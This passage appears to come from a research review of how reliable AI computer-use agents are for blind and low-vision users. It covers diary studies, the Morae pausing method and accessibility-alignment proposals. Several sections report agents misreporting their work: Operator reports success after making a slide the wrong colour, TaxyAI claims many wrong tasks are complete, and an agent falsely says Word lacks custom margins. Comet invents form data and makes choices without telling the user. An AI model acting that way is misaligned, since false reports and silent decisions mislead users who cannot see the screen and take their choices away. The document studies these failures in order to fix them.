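The magnified condition also has gaps. According to the prompt, the setup is Windows display scaling, which normally enlarges everything and rearranges it to fit the screen, but part of the desktop is out of view, as with a magnifier. Either way, the agent saw a smaller area with no blur, trouble with contrast or loss of visual field. By contrast, the engineer whom Colazzo and Anzillotti studied has no sight in one eye and a visual field below 3% in the other, and uses zoom with inverted colours. The condition's 150% magnification is also a mild test of panning, because someone who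 needs 400% sees about 6% of the desktop at a time.

### Why take the mouse away?

An agent working for a blind person does not need to give up the mouse, and it is slower and fails more often without one. If the user hands over the whole task and only wants the result, the agent's score under default conditions is the relevant one.

The keyboard matters once the user has to do part of the work. Suppose an agent fills in half a form by clicking, then stops because it needs a password. A sighted user can see the empty field, but a blind user has to continue from wherever the keyboard focus is. Because the agent only clicked, it hasn't tested whether the remaining fields can be reached by keyboard. An agent that was good with the keyboard could find a route to the password field, leave the focus there and tell the user which keys to press next. It would need the same skill to teach someone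 to do a task without the agent.

The blind and low-vision participants told the researchers that an agent should support their way of working rather than replace it. They wanted it to suggest a next step or a shortcut, take over routine parts of a task when asked, make its actions easy to undo, and describe what it was doing in language that works with a screen reader.

This reply to the objection is sound, but the study did not test shared work, since no participant used an agent. A keyboard-only agent could complete its part and still leave the focus in the wrong window, while an agent that clicks could move the focus to the right place just before it hands over. An agent that combines keyboard and mouse might well be the best design. A direct test would interrupt the agent and measure whether a screen-reader user could find their place and finish the task. The keyboard-only score shows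 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was weak at a skill that shared work often needs, but not how often sharing would fail.

### Newer models and other disabilities

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and as of early December 2026 no one appears to have published a rerun of the three conditions on a newer model. The October reanalysis used the old recordings. The default score is certainly too low for today's best agents, judging by their near-perfect results on browser-based office tasks. The size of the drop may also have changed. A stronger model should fail to save its work less often and have learned more shortcuts, but it still cannot respond to speech it does not receive.

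Researchers have built agents that receive a screen reader's output, mainly to check websites and apps. *TaskAudit*, by Zhong and colleagues, completed 287 of 299 tasks through a screen reader on mobile screens that had no apparent faults. Seven of the 12 failures came from incomplete instructions and five from content that had changed before the agent started, rather than from trouble using the screen reader. But each task involved a single element, such as a button or text field, so the result does not show whether an agent could keep its place through a long task in several programs.

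*A11yLTLNav* (2026) adapts that approach to websites and Orca, a screen reader for Linux. Its instructions warn the agent that Orca's reading position and the browser's keyboard focus can differ. Screen-reader users have to track both, and the A11y-CUA agent had no spoken information to help it do so. Rerunning the 60 tasks with this kind of feedback would approximate screen-reader use much better.

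Magnification has been studied even less. *RealGUINoise* (2026) tests how well agents perform on altered interfaces, but its scaling test shrinks text and controls, whereas a magnifier enlarges them. Kodandaram and colleagues studied blind people using agents in their daily work, but did not limit the agents to a keyboard or a magnified view.

The A11y-CUA conditions also leave out switches and voice control, and each would need its own test. A test for deaf users could remove the sound and check whether the agent detects that a video has no captions. Cognitive disabilities are harder to approximate by restricting an agent, because users may struggle to follow what the agent did or remember what they asked it to do.

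## Reliability in the daily work of blind users

In the A11y-CUA study, researchers chose the tasks and no disabled person used the agents. Kodandaram and colleagues instead had eight blind people use an agent on their own computers for three weeks, and published the results in September 2026. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and fully completed 52.5% of the 1,258 commands people gave it. Most of its failures were of kinds any user would run into, but some of them were probably worse for a blind user than for a sighted one.

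### The diary study

The participants were 24 to 68 years old and rated their skills from beginner to expert. Four preferred the screen reader JAWS and four preferred NVDA. They gave commands through OLLA, the researchers' screen-reader-friendly layer. At each step, OLLA sent the model the command, a screenshot, the accessibility tree and a record of recent steps, then carried out the model's chosen action through Windows' accessibility interface. The model returned "done" to mark the task as finished. The agent therefore had the whole screen, the tree and the ability to click, with none of the restrictions in the A11y-CUA test.

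The researchers encouraged participants to give at least ten commands a day, but the average was seven or eight. Many commands were variations on the same request, such as inserting a 4 by 4 table and later a 15 by 15 one. Grouping these left 304 distinct requests. Document editing made up 24% of the commands and spreadsheet work 17%. The rest included changing settings, managing files and playing media. Nearly half the commands were for Word, Excel, PowerPoint or OneNote, and none were for web applications.

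Participants chose which tasks to attempt, which affects the success rate. Some avoided using the agent for banking, passwords and personal documents. The study may have made them more cautious, since OLLA recorded screenshots for the researchers. Others stopped trying types of task that had failed several times. For instance, some participants who had trouble with advanced formatting in Word avoided similar edits in OneNote. Dropping the tasks that kept failing would make the agent look more reliable than it was.

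The study also left out people with low vision who rely on magnifiers or high contrast. For them, the closest evidence from actual use is still the single session Colazzo and Anzillotti ran with one engineer.

### Scoring and replaying the commands

Four annotators first did each task themselves to find the shortest sequence of necessary steps. They then read the record of each attempt separately and gave it one of three labels:

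- Success: the agent completed the whole task.
- Partial completion: the agent completed at least one necessary step but did not finish.
- Failure: the agent made no valid progress, produced a wrong result or got stuck in a loop.

The annotators agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and settled their differences by discussion. For partially completed tasks, the researchers also calculated step progress, the share of necessary steps the agent completed before it failed.

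After the diary period, the researchers gave the same commands to four other models. They opened a fresh copy of the program for each attempt and kept the instructions, inputs and available actions the same.

| Model | Success | Partial completion | Failure | Step progress in partial completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (during the diary) | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% | 65.6% |
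| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 60.6% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 (7B) | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 53.0% |

The better models failed outright far less often, but every model left about a third of the tasks only partly done. GPT-5's four-point lead over Claude means little, because GPT-5 worked on the participants' own computers while the other models started from a clean copy of each program. The paper's margins of error (49.8% to 55.3% for GPT-5) are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 1,258 commands were independent tests, even though the commands came from eight people who often repeated themselves.

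A bigger problem is that the breakdown by program appears to have been calculated from the totals rather than counted. GPT-5 left between 22 and 100 commands unfinished in each of the 12 programs, and in every program between 71% and 73% of those count as partial completions. With so few commands, the shares should vary much more by chance. Each program's number of partial completions is exactly 72% of its unfinished commands, rounded, and 72% is GPT-5's overall share. The other models' figures are almost as regular. The researchers have released their records, so someone could recount them, but until then the differences between programs deserve little weight.

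These rates are also out of date. The study used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, and the best 2026 agents' near-perfect scores on browser-based office tasks suggest that a current model would do much better. The software around the model matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 48.5% in this study, although its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, completed 78% of the A11y-CUA tasks in its normal setup. The tasks differed, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a newer model evidently does not guarantee a higher success rate in every product. Replaying the released commands with a late-2026 agent would be an inexpensive and useful test.

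### How the agents failed

The agents did best when a command matched a control they could easily find, such as changing a font, inserting a small table or opening a menu. Beginners would gain more from this than experienced screen-reader users, who need the least help with these tasks because they can often do them with a few keystrokes.

GPT-5 failed to finish 597 commands. In 25% of these, it tried to use something that wasn't there, such as a control with an invented name or a screen position that missed the button. For example, when a user wanted to protect a Word document with a password, the model wrongly looked for "Protect Document" on the Home tab. An attempt could have several faults, so the percentages for different failure types overlap.

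In another 21%, the control existed but the agent had to open something else to reach it. Word offers a small grid for choosing the size of a new table, but a larger table needs a dialog box. When told to insert a 15-by-15 table, agents stopped at the edge of the grid. They could set narrow margins, which are listed in a menu, but had trouble with custom margins, which also need a dialog box. In one case, the agent told the user that Word had no such option.

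GPT-5 also relied on what it had learned about a program instead of the interface it was using. For example, it sometimes followed Word's procedures in OneNote, where they did not work. This happened in 17% of its unsuccessful attempts, compared with 8% for the other four models combined. Perhaps a model with more knowledge of Word is more likely to apply it wrongly to similar programs. A related error was choosing the default, as when a user wanted a 3D pie chart and the agent picked the first pie chart available.

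Some agents started correctly but then dropped part of the command. When told to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, they sometimes changed only the font. GPT-5 dropped requirements like this in 21% of its 431 partial completions. Agents also lost track of where they had been. One created a new Excel sheet as instructed but could not return to the previous sheet because it could no longer identify it.

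The last type of failure came at the end of a task. In 18% of its partial completions, GPT-5 stopped too early, carried on without achieving anything or repeated an action. In one Excel task, an agent created the sheet the user wanted but kept adding more because it never returned "done". In another task, it chose the right format to save a Word file as a PDF but never pressed the final Save button. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often made the same mistake in the A11y-CUA test.

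### What a failure costs a blind user

Nothing in these failures suggests that they happen more often to blind people, since an agent can forget the font size for any user. However, the study had no sighted comparison group, so it cannot show whether the failure rates differ. Participants also did not do the same tasks without the agent, OLLA, so the study cannot show whether it saved them time.

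The harm a failure does depends on how the user finds out about it. In one attempt, an agent put a page number on the right of the footer instead of in the centre. A sighted user would probably notice this at a glance. A screen-reader user who went to the footer would hear the number, but typically not its alignment unless they asked for it or had set the screen reader to announce it. A blind user could therefore send the document without noticing the mistake. An unfinished PDF export is easier to catch. If the Save dialog is still open, the user's next key press goes to the dialog, and the screen reader will probably say something unexpected. If the agent makes no progress and reports this, a blind user is only slightly worse off than a sighted one.

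Wrong explanations may also do more harm to someone who delegated a task because they didn't know the menus. If an agent wrongly says that Word has no custom margins, a sighted person can open the Margins menu and see the option, while a blind person can find it with the arrow keys but must first doubt the agent enough to look.

Because the agent succeeds only about half the time, the user has to check every result that matters, including those of the 661 commands that GPT-5 completed. If checking a result means navigating to it once, the A11y-CUA recordings suggest that a blind user needs about seven times as many actions as a sighted user to check the same work. This is only an estimate, since neither study measured checking directly.

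A partly completed task can be more trouble for a blind user than an attempt that changed nothing, even though it scores higher. An agent with GPT-5's average step progress would complete about six steps of a nine-step task. A sighted user can often see where the agent stopped, but a blind user may have to go through the document to find out, or undo everything and start again.

The most useful number for a blind user would be how often the agent failed without the user noticing. An agent that completes 80% of tasks and reports its failures may be more useful to a blind person than one that completes 90% and always reports success. After each attempt, participants could fill in a short survey on how it had gone, and annotators later judged many of the same attempts from the records. Comparing the survey answers with the annotators' judgments would give a rough rate of unnoticed failures,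 but the paper does not report one.

### Help short of full automation

In interviews after the three weeks, participants described several uses for an agent besides doing a whole task for them. They wanted it to explain a chart, a layout or an unfamiliar dialog box before they decided what to do. When they got stuck, they wanted it to tell them where they were, what had changed and what to do next, so that they could carry on themselves. One participant hoped an agent could explain how a program is organised, so that "I can learn to do it myself the next time". Participants also wanted the agent to ask before doing anything hard to undo.

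They were still happy to delegate some work, especially tedious or technical jobs such as formatting, managing files and installing screen-reader add-ons.

About a fifth of the commands were for finding something in an interface or fixing a problem, which partly fits this picture. But the researchers had suggested both kinds of task in their instructions, so the share is weak evidence of what people would ask for on their own.

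Some experimental evidence supports guiding users through a task instead of doing it for them. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes AskEase, an assistant that gives screen-reader users step-by-step instructions. In a test with 12 of these users, AskEase significantly increased task success and reduced effort and frustration. Guidance also has an advantage when the model is wrong. If the model sends someone to a button that doesn't exist, they find out when they look for it, whereas an agent acting alone may press something else.

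### Browsing by conversation

A conversational browser falls between guidance and full automation. The Italian research project PROTECT developed one called ConWeb, a browser extension that turns a web page into a tree of its contents and lets the user explore it by talking. OpenAI's GPT-4o works out what the user wants, and a small program for that type of request then acts on the page and prepares the reply. Because the user makes one request at a time, ConWeb does less unsupervised than OLLA.

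*Conversational AI for Digital Accessibility* (Esposito, Lanzilotti and colleagues, 2026) compared this way of browsing with screen readers in an experiment with 30 blind and low-vision participants. *Participatory Design for Creating Conversational Agents to Improve Web Accessibility* (Costabile, Lanzilotti and colleagues) had described the design after the first 11 people took part. Each participant used both ConWeb and a screen reader, in random order, on the city of Bari's website. The four tasks were to find out how to book an appointment, which services people visited most, how to request an electronic identity card and how to pay the waste tax. Participants filled in two questionnaires about each tool.

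The researchers reported better task success and user experience with ConWeb, according to *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026). PROTECT's own summary is also favourable but gives no figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear. In a set of slides, Matera (2026), one of the researchers, lists lower mental effort and easier use among the benefits. The slides give the number of participants as 50, not 30, without explaining the difference.

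The study's design makes it hard to compare the tools' speed. Participants had to think aloud while a screen reader was talking or ConWeb was listening for a request, which could disrupt either tool. The researchers had also built ConWeb and demonstrated it to participants beforehand, which may have encouraged kinder ratings. Still, each person tried both tools on the same site, so differences in skill between participants cannot explain the result.

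All four tasks were about finding information. ConWeb's success with them is a good sign for people who want help getting around a confusing website, but it is weak evidence of how reliably an agent could submit a form or edit a document.

### Shopping by voice

Shopping is harder to check because much of the information is in the pictures. *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 Korean adults who were blind or had severe low vision and who shopped on Naver Shopping with OpenAI's Operator. Each participant spoke to the agent for 50 minutes and then gave an hour-long interview. A researcher typed in what they said to the agent, which kept speech-recognition errors out of the study. The analysis used 226 communication logs and 13 hours of interviews to examine what participants wanted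 from the agent, and did not score its success.

Participants used the agent partly as a substitute for seeing what other people wear and buy. All 12 asked for popular products and summaries of reviews. They also asked about trends, exact shades such as "melange gray", and which colours go together. Someone with a good screen reader and a fully labelled page would still lack much of this information, so an agent can do more than work around bad web design.

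Long spoken answers were hard to remember. Participants could comfortably compare about three products at once, fewer than the five that earlier research on voice interfaces had suggested. They preferred to hear the name, price and rating first and ask for details later. Open-ended requests were also difficult because participants didn't always know what the options were. They liked it when the agent listed them, such as the available styles of jeans.

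Participants also repeatedly asked the agent to double-check an item before adding it to the cart. This fits the argument that checking regularly takes blind users time and effort, though again there was no sighted group for comparison. An agent that has mistaken navy for black in a product photo may also repeat the mistake when asked to check. Participants worried about such errors and about letting the agent handle payment, a step the study left out.

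Shin and colleagues note that they did not include people born with a visual impairment, who might care less about exact shades or want them described differently. Because the participants' words were typed in, the study also avoided speech recognition errors, which would matter a great deal to someone whose speech the software often mishears. None of the studies of OLLA, ConWeb and voice shopping set out to include people with motor, speech, hearing or cognitive disabilities, so they provide little evidence of how reliable agents are for those groups.

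## Checking and steering an agent without seeing the screen

The blind shoppers in the voice study kept asking the agent to double-check because they had few other ways to find out what it had done. Checking means finding out what an agent did and whether the result is right. Control means deciding what it does, by choosing between options, approving a step, stopping it or undoing its work. A user can have one without the other. An agent might describe every click but give the user no say in any of them, or require the user to approve each payment without any way to find out what is in the cart.

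*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes failures of both kinds. In one test, OpenAI's browser agent Operator was asked to make a slide's background purple, but it turned the slide light blue and reported success. A sighted user would see the wrong colour at once, but for a blind user this is a silent failure. In another case, an agent called TaxyAI was booking a flight and reached a decision point, a step at which several actions fit the request and the right one depends on what the user prefers. It kept the site's default date, travel class and number of travellers without asking or telling the user.

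### Progress that only a sighted user can follow

Operator worked in a remote browser and showed its progress as a live picture of the page with short text updates. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent handed control to the user to enter passwords and payment details, and it was supposed to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email. It also had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, in which the user had to supervise closely and catch mistakes directly. Blind users cannot supervise an agent through a picture. Blind participants who later tried Operator told Peng and colleagues that it was easy to instruct, but that they could not check the results themselves because their screen readers could not access the remote page.

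A user who is asked for approval only at the end can still miss choices the agent made earlier. Peng and colleagues instructed TaxyAI to ask before the final step of anything with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before adding an item to a cart. Under that rule, an agent that finds three equally cheap drinks picks one by itself. When it asks whether to place the order, the user can accept or refuse that drink but has no reason to suspect there were two others.

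### A week with an agent that did not ask

To find out how often this happens, Peng and colleagues had four people spend a week using TaxyAI for their everyday web tasks. Two were totally blind, two were legally blind, and none had used such an agent before. TaxyAI was an open-source Chrome extension that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 by default. It listed its steps and reasoning in a panel, and the researchers gave participants a guide to reading that list.

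The participants entered 638 different queries. Of these, 22 were greetings or compliments, 12 were questions about what a website could do, and 28 asked for something impossible, such as booking a hotel on the retailer Target's website. That left 576 tasks the agent could in principle have done. It reported 484 of them as complete.

Only 189 of the 484 cases were correct. In 113, the agent did the task wrong, for example by adding an item to the cart as the cheapest without sorting the results by price. The other 182 involved unclear preferences. In 107 of these, the user had left something out, such as the date of a flight or what "best" meant in a request for the best chocolate. In the remaining 75, several options fitted the request equally well.

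A report of "completed" was therefore wrong more often than right. The standard was strict, though, because the researchers counted every task with an unclear preference as a mistake, even if the user would have been happy with the result. The 113 plain errors, which would be mistakes by any standard, make up 23% of the tasks the agent reported as complete. Two annotators sorted the queries. Both labelled the first 100, and they agreed less about whether a preference was unclear (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether the agent had finished the task (0.94).

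In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed these decision points. In 95% of cases, they had not known there was more than one valid option. Most exceptions occurred when a user had forgotten a detail, such as the time of a meeting, and then came across the default the agent had used. One participant said that "without this interview I wouldn't know" about the other products at the same price.

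Each participant also did six of the tasks from the field study with the agent and with a screen reader alone. They completed 40% of the tasks with the agent and 25% without it, and took 42 seconds per task instead of 217. The agent was clearly faster, but its advantage in completed tasks is uncertain. There were only 24 tasks, and 40% of 24 is not a whole number, so it is unclear how the researchers scored them. Half the tasks involved unclear preferences, and the paper does not explain whether an arbitrary choice counted as success. The 25% completion rate with a screen reader alone is also far below the 85% that blind and low-vision people achieved with their own tools in the A11y-CUA study. These tasks may have been unusually hard, since people had wanted to hand them over.

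Participants liked the agent anyway. They wanted it to describe the differences between options, list the details still missing, make its progress audible and confirm the result. They also wanted to learn how to do the task themselves when the agent could not.

### How Morae decides when to pause

Peng and colleagues built Morae, a version of TaxyAI, to meet these requests. Before each step, Morae decides whether to continue or to stop and ask the user. It runs on GPT-4o, which receives the user's request, a simplified copy of the page's code, a screenshot and a list of the actions so far. The researchers developed the method on 54 of the 182 tasks with unclear preferences and kept the other 128 for testing.

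In one example, a user asks Morae to "Add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to my cart" on Target's website. Asking about flavours straight away could waste the user's time, because there might be only one cheapest product. Morae therefore first plans its actions and marks some as critical. A critical action either applies a condition the user has set or reveals information the agent needs to tell whether the user has a choice to make. Here, the critical actions are searching for sweetened sparkling water and sorting the results by price.

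The model then writes questions about possible ambiguities, such as whether several products share the lowest price or whether the user has left out a quantity. It answers each one with "yes", "no", "unanswerable and proceed" or "not important and proceed". If any answer is "yes", the ambiguity indicator, A, is 1. Otherwise A is 0.

A second indicator, I, records whether the agent has enough information for the user to make an informed choice. If the agent has found three flavours at the same price but not their ratings, I is 0. Once it has the ratings, I is 1. The two indicators and the list of critical actions determine what happens next:

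| Situation | What Morae does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical actions remain | Carries them out | Searches and sorts by price |
| A = 1 and I = 0 | Gathers more details | Looks up the ratings of the three cheapest drinks |
| A = 1 and I = 1 | Pauses and asks | Presents the three flavours with their ratings |
| A = 0 | Continues with the plan | Adds the chosen drink to the cart |

When Morae pauses, it plays a distinct tone and builds a small form for the choice, with headings that screen reader users can jump between. The three drinks would appear as radio buttons. For a flight, the form might have fields for the date and travel class, and Morae would report which defaults the site had filled in. The user can also reply in text.

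Other features help the user check Morae's work. Morae plays different sounds for clicking and typing, and confirms when an action has succeeded. After a task, the user can ask a different model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to inspect the result. A second model is less likely to repeat a mistake such as the blue slide, but the paper doesn't report how many mistakes it catches. Morae can also explain how to do a task by hand, with shortcuts for the user's screen reader.

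The method's weak point is that the same model reads the page, writes the questions and answers them. If it overlooks two of the three drinks, it will answer "no" and continue without pausing, as TaxyAI did.

### Morae against Operator

Peng and colleagues tested the pausing method on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which needed a pause. On tasks that needed one, an agent succeeded only if it paused at exactly the step the researchers had marked. On the rest, it had to complete every step without pausing. Each agent attempted each task three times.

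| | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success when a pause was needed | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success when no pause was needed | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Success overall | 55.2% | 53.1% |
| Pauses that came at the right step | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Necessary pauses that the agent made | 69.8% | 59.1% |

Morae was better than Operator at noticing when the user had a choice, but worse on tasks where the agent didn't need to ask the user anything. Four in ten of its pauses came at the wrong time. Morae was also less capable to begin with, because it used a general model, while OpenAI had trained Operator specifically to use interfaces.

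The overall difference of 2.1 points could easily be due to chance, and it also depends on the even split between the two kinds of task. Given the success rates in the table, Morae completes more tasks than Operator only if more than about 42% of them need a pause. In the field study, 182 of the 484 tasks reported as complete (38%) had unclear preferences. With that mix, Operator would have been about one point ahead. Excluding the 113 plain errors raises the share to 49%, which would put Morae ahead. Which agent completes more tasks therefore depends on what people ask for, but Morae leaves its user with fewer unnoticed choices regardless of the mix.

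A simpler version of Morae, told only to pause whenever a preference was unclear and given three examples, made just 19% of the necessary pauses. Having the model write new questions at every step raised this to 58%, but two-thirds of its pauses were then mistimed, often because it asked before it had sorted or filtered anything. Having it do the critical actions first fixed much of the mistiming.

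### Ten people try three agents

In a second study, ten people (seven totally blind and three legally blind) used TaxyAI, Operator and Morae for nine tasks on Target, Google Calendar and Google Docs. The order of the agents varied from person to person.

| Average per participant | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of nine | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the participant's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
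| Time per task | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Awareness of results, out of 7 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

Everyone preferred Morae, although it took the longest. The extra time looks smaller relative to the number of tasks completed. If the average times include failed tasks, all three agents took between 190 and 215 seconds per completed task.

Participants also ended up with more varied choices when they used Morae. Entropy, which is 0 when everyone ends up with the same option and rises as the choices spread out, was 1.58 with Morae, 0.86 with Operator and 0.22 with TaxyAI. Variety matters only when people want different things, as these participants did, and TaxyAI gave nearly all of them the same option.

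The study can't show how much of this came from pausing. Unlike Operator, Morae also had sounds and spoken confirmations, and it worked in the participant's own browser, where a screen reader could inspect the result. Operator might have scored much better for awareness of results with the same pauses if a screen reader could have read its page. As with ConWeb, the researchers were testing a tool they had built.

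### Agents since Operator

These scores are now out of date. OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 and folded it into ChatGPT that July. Newer agents make far fewer plain errors. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a version of the benchmark that supplied some of the A11y-CUA tasks, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). But even an agent that never misses a button still lacks information about a user's preferences, such as which flavour they like.

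OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as filling in routine gaps from context and asking "focused questions when the answer could change the outcome". In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the model can continue other work while it waits for a reply. If none comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions, except for consequential decisions. This is close to what Morae's users wanted. How long the agent waits matters for screen-reader users, who may still be finding the question or listening to the options. An assumption is also less sensible when the user is unlikely to notice a mistake.

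Most benchmarks give an agent no credit for stopping to ask. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) presents an exception, NeXUI, a set of 225 web tasks designed around nonvisual use. In 43 of the tasks, the agent has to return control to the user before an important step. For example, it should fill in a payment to a contact but not press the final button. It also has to explain each step, and it must not report a change before it can observe it. An agent that followed this last rule would have fewer silent failures.

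Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of the three Google models that Patapati tested, succeeded on 11 of 25 tasks. This is weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. The models received no screenshots, and each task accepts only one route, so an agent that reached the goal another way would fail. Patapati scored the explanations against written criteria, which may not match what a blind listener finds helpful.

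### One expert's session with Comet

There is little evidence from people using more recent products. In one example, at the end of May 2026, Colazzo and Anzillotti watched the engineer with very low vision use Comet for the first time.

Comet showed its clicks on the page but gave no non-visual sign of progress, which made it hard for the user to check what it was doing. It also chose a product option without telling him, which took that decision away from him. By making up form data, it again made its work hard to check and decided something that was his to decide.

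Even if the participant had been chosen at random, an error in the only session would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. He was also far from typical, since he could tell that Comet was still busy because he had some sight and knew about AI. A totally blind beginner would have had neither advantage. No sighted person did the same tasks, so Comet may well invent form data for sighted users too, though they could read it on the screen before submitting the form. Colazzo and Anzillotti state that their findings do not generalise to visually impaired people as a whole.

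### When a question is worth its cost

The rule given earlier for a user with a tremor weighed the burden of a question against the burden of correcting a mistake. For a blind user, the chance of noticing the mistake matters as well. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, d the chance that the user notices in time to fix it, L the loss if they don't, and q the cost of a question. Asking then pays when

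p(1 − d)L > q.

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a train for "next Friday", which could mean either of two dates. The agent has a 10% chance of picking the wrong date, and sorting out a wrong ticket takes 60 minutes. Hearing a question, answering it and getting back to other work takes the user 2 minutes. These figures are invented.

A sighted user who sees the date on the page might notice a mistake 90% of the time. The expected loss from not asking is 0.1 × 0.1 × 60, or 0.6 minutes, so the agent should go ahead without asking. A blind user who hears only "Your train is booked" might notice 30% of the time. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.7 × 60, or 4.2 minutes, so the agent should ask. With these values of p, L and q, asking is worthwhile for anyone who would notice fewer than two-thirds of the mistakes.

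If the blind user has to listen to a long question and every option in turn, q might rise to 5 minutes. That is more than the 4.2 minutes they lose on average when the agent doesn't ask, so the question takes too long to be worth asking. The agent still doesn't serve both users equally well, because the blind user loses seven times as much on average as the sighted one.

The developer can make the question quicker to answer by offering fewer options and giving the main difference between them first. The developer can also raise d, the blind user's chance of noticing a mistake. Shin and colleagues recommend that a shopping agent double-check a selection with a statement instead of a question. "Booking for Friday 11 December" takes a few seconds to hear and needs no reply. If the statement raised d to 80%, the expected loss would fall to 1.2 minutes, and a separate question would not be worth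 asking even if it took only 2 minutes. The agent has to make the statement before it pays, while the user can still object.

The rule leaves out the time it takes to fix a mistake the user notices. If C is that time, the agent should ask when p(dC + (1 − d)L) > q. Suppose a person with a tremor can see the wrong date 90% of the time but needs 20 minutes to correct it. The expected loss is 0.1 × (18 + 6), or 2.4 minutes, so the agent should ask a 2-minute question after all. Both versions of the rule assume that the user's answer resolves the uncertainty. Someone with a cognitive disability may find the question confusing or forget why the agent asked it, so pausing to ask could create a new problem without preventing the original mistake. Peng and colleagues suggest simpler text for people with cognitive disabilities and adjustable controls for people with motor disabilities, but they tested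 neither.

Users with the same disability also differ in what they want from an agent. One participant in the Morae study was comfortable letting the agent proceed alone but thought that other blind people would want more pauses. Another wanted to hear how confident the agent was. The blind people in the diary study by Kodandaram and colleagues wanted an agent to ask before doing anything important or hard to undo. Peng and colleagues propose scoring how necessary a pause is at each step. The agent would pause when the score passed a threshold, which it would learn from each user's behaviour and lower for steps such as payments.

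Learning the threshold from behaviour could go wrong for the people who most need the pauses. When a sighted user never corrects the agent, it is probably guessing well, but a blind user may simply not have noticed its mistakes. An agent that treats that silence as approval will ask them less and less often.

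## The argument for a distinct design target

An agent that takes a blind user's silence for approval assumes that the user would have seen a mistake and objected. Hu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argue that developers build assumptions like this into agents generally. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers assume that users can check an agent's work by looking, can undo its errors cheaply and see what the agent sees.
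2. These assumptions fail for blind and visually impaired users.
3. Neither more capable models nor a better interface will remove the failures that result.
4. Accessibility therefore needs its own objectives and tests.

Few people would dispute that a blind user can't check an agent's work by looking at it. People disagree about whether better models or better interfaces will solve this problem without a distinct design target.

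### What developers assume about users

The verification assumption, as the paper calls it, is that a user can quickly check the agent's output, usually by eye. The error-tolerance assumption is that mistakes are visible and the user can fix them by trying again. The shared-context assumption is that the user and the agent perceive the same surroundings. Blind people often depend on the agent to describe those surroundings, so an agent that misreads a page may also misdescribe it to the person checking its work.

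Hu and colleagues trace four kinds of failure to these assumptions. An agent may act on wrong information without revealing any doubt, or invent something plausible to fill a gap. It may decide too much or too little by itself. It may also talk so much or at such a bad moment that the user can't attend to anything else. One failure can lead to another. After an error the agent didn't flag, a user may start checking everything it says, which is tiring. An agent that asks about trivial matters leaves the user with less attention for serious questions.

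They also count loss of privacy among the special risks of assistance. Their examples include camera views of people's homes, but a screenshot poses a similar risk. A sighted user can see an open bank statement and close it before starting an agent, but a blind user may not know it is on the screen.

On a computer, the three assumptions don't matter equally. The paper's clearest examples of errors that nobody can safely correct by trial are physical, such as a dangerous walking route or an uncertain dose of medicine. A blind user who knows about a mistake in a document can often undo it with one keystroke, as anyone else can. A payment or a sent email is hard for anybody to take back. For computer-use agents, the argument therefore rests mostly on how hard errors are to notice.

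The assumptions fail differently for people with other disabilities. A person with a tremor sees the same screen as the agent and can usually check its work, but may need a long time to undo an error. Someone with a cognitive disability may see every step and still find it hard to judge whether it was right. A deaf user who asks for a summary of a video without captions can't check the summary against the soundtrack. These are reasons to expect similar failures, but Hu and colleagues offer no evidence about these groups.

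### The four dimensions of accessibility alignment

In AI research, alignment usually means making a system pursue the goals its users or developers intend. Hu and colleagues divide accessibility alignment into four dimensions. The last column of the table below applies each one to an agent that books a train.

| Dimension | What it requires | When booking a train |
|---|---|---|
| Goal alignment | Success includes safety, reliable critical details and a way to recover from errors | The booking succeeds only if the user can learn the date and price before paying |
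| Interaction alignment | Short, structured messages, with confirmations and corrections that work without sight | The agent gives the date first and lets the user change it without starting again |
| Risk alignment | When unsure, the agent asks, pauses, proposes something safer or declines; it collects little private data | The agent stops if "next Friday" could mean two dates, and never reads a card number aloud |
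| Lifecycle alignment | Logs, feedback and careful updates keep the agent reliable over time | The company notices and reverses an update that stops the agent announcing the date |

Goal alignment would change testing the most, because an agent could finish a task and still fail. For an agent that reads medicine labels, Hu and colleagues would measure, among other things, the precision and recall of its refusals to answer. Precision is the share of its refusals that were justified, and recall is the share of unreadable labels on which it refused. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are unreadable, and the agent refuses 25 labels, including 18 of the unreadable ones. Its precision is 72% and its recall is 90%. An agent that refused every label would have perfect recall but only 20% precision, so a developer couldn't score well on both measures just by making the agent cautious. The tests of Morae also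 measured the precision and recall of its pauses.

The other dimensions are less novel. Much of interaction alignment is ordinary accessible design, and lifecycle alignment is largely careful maintenance.

### What the 778 tasks can support

To find out what blind and visually impaired people need from an assistant, Hu and colleagues surveyed publications from 2012 to 2025 in computer vision, generative AI, robotics and human-computer interaction. They sorted the 778 tasks they extracted into four groups:

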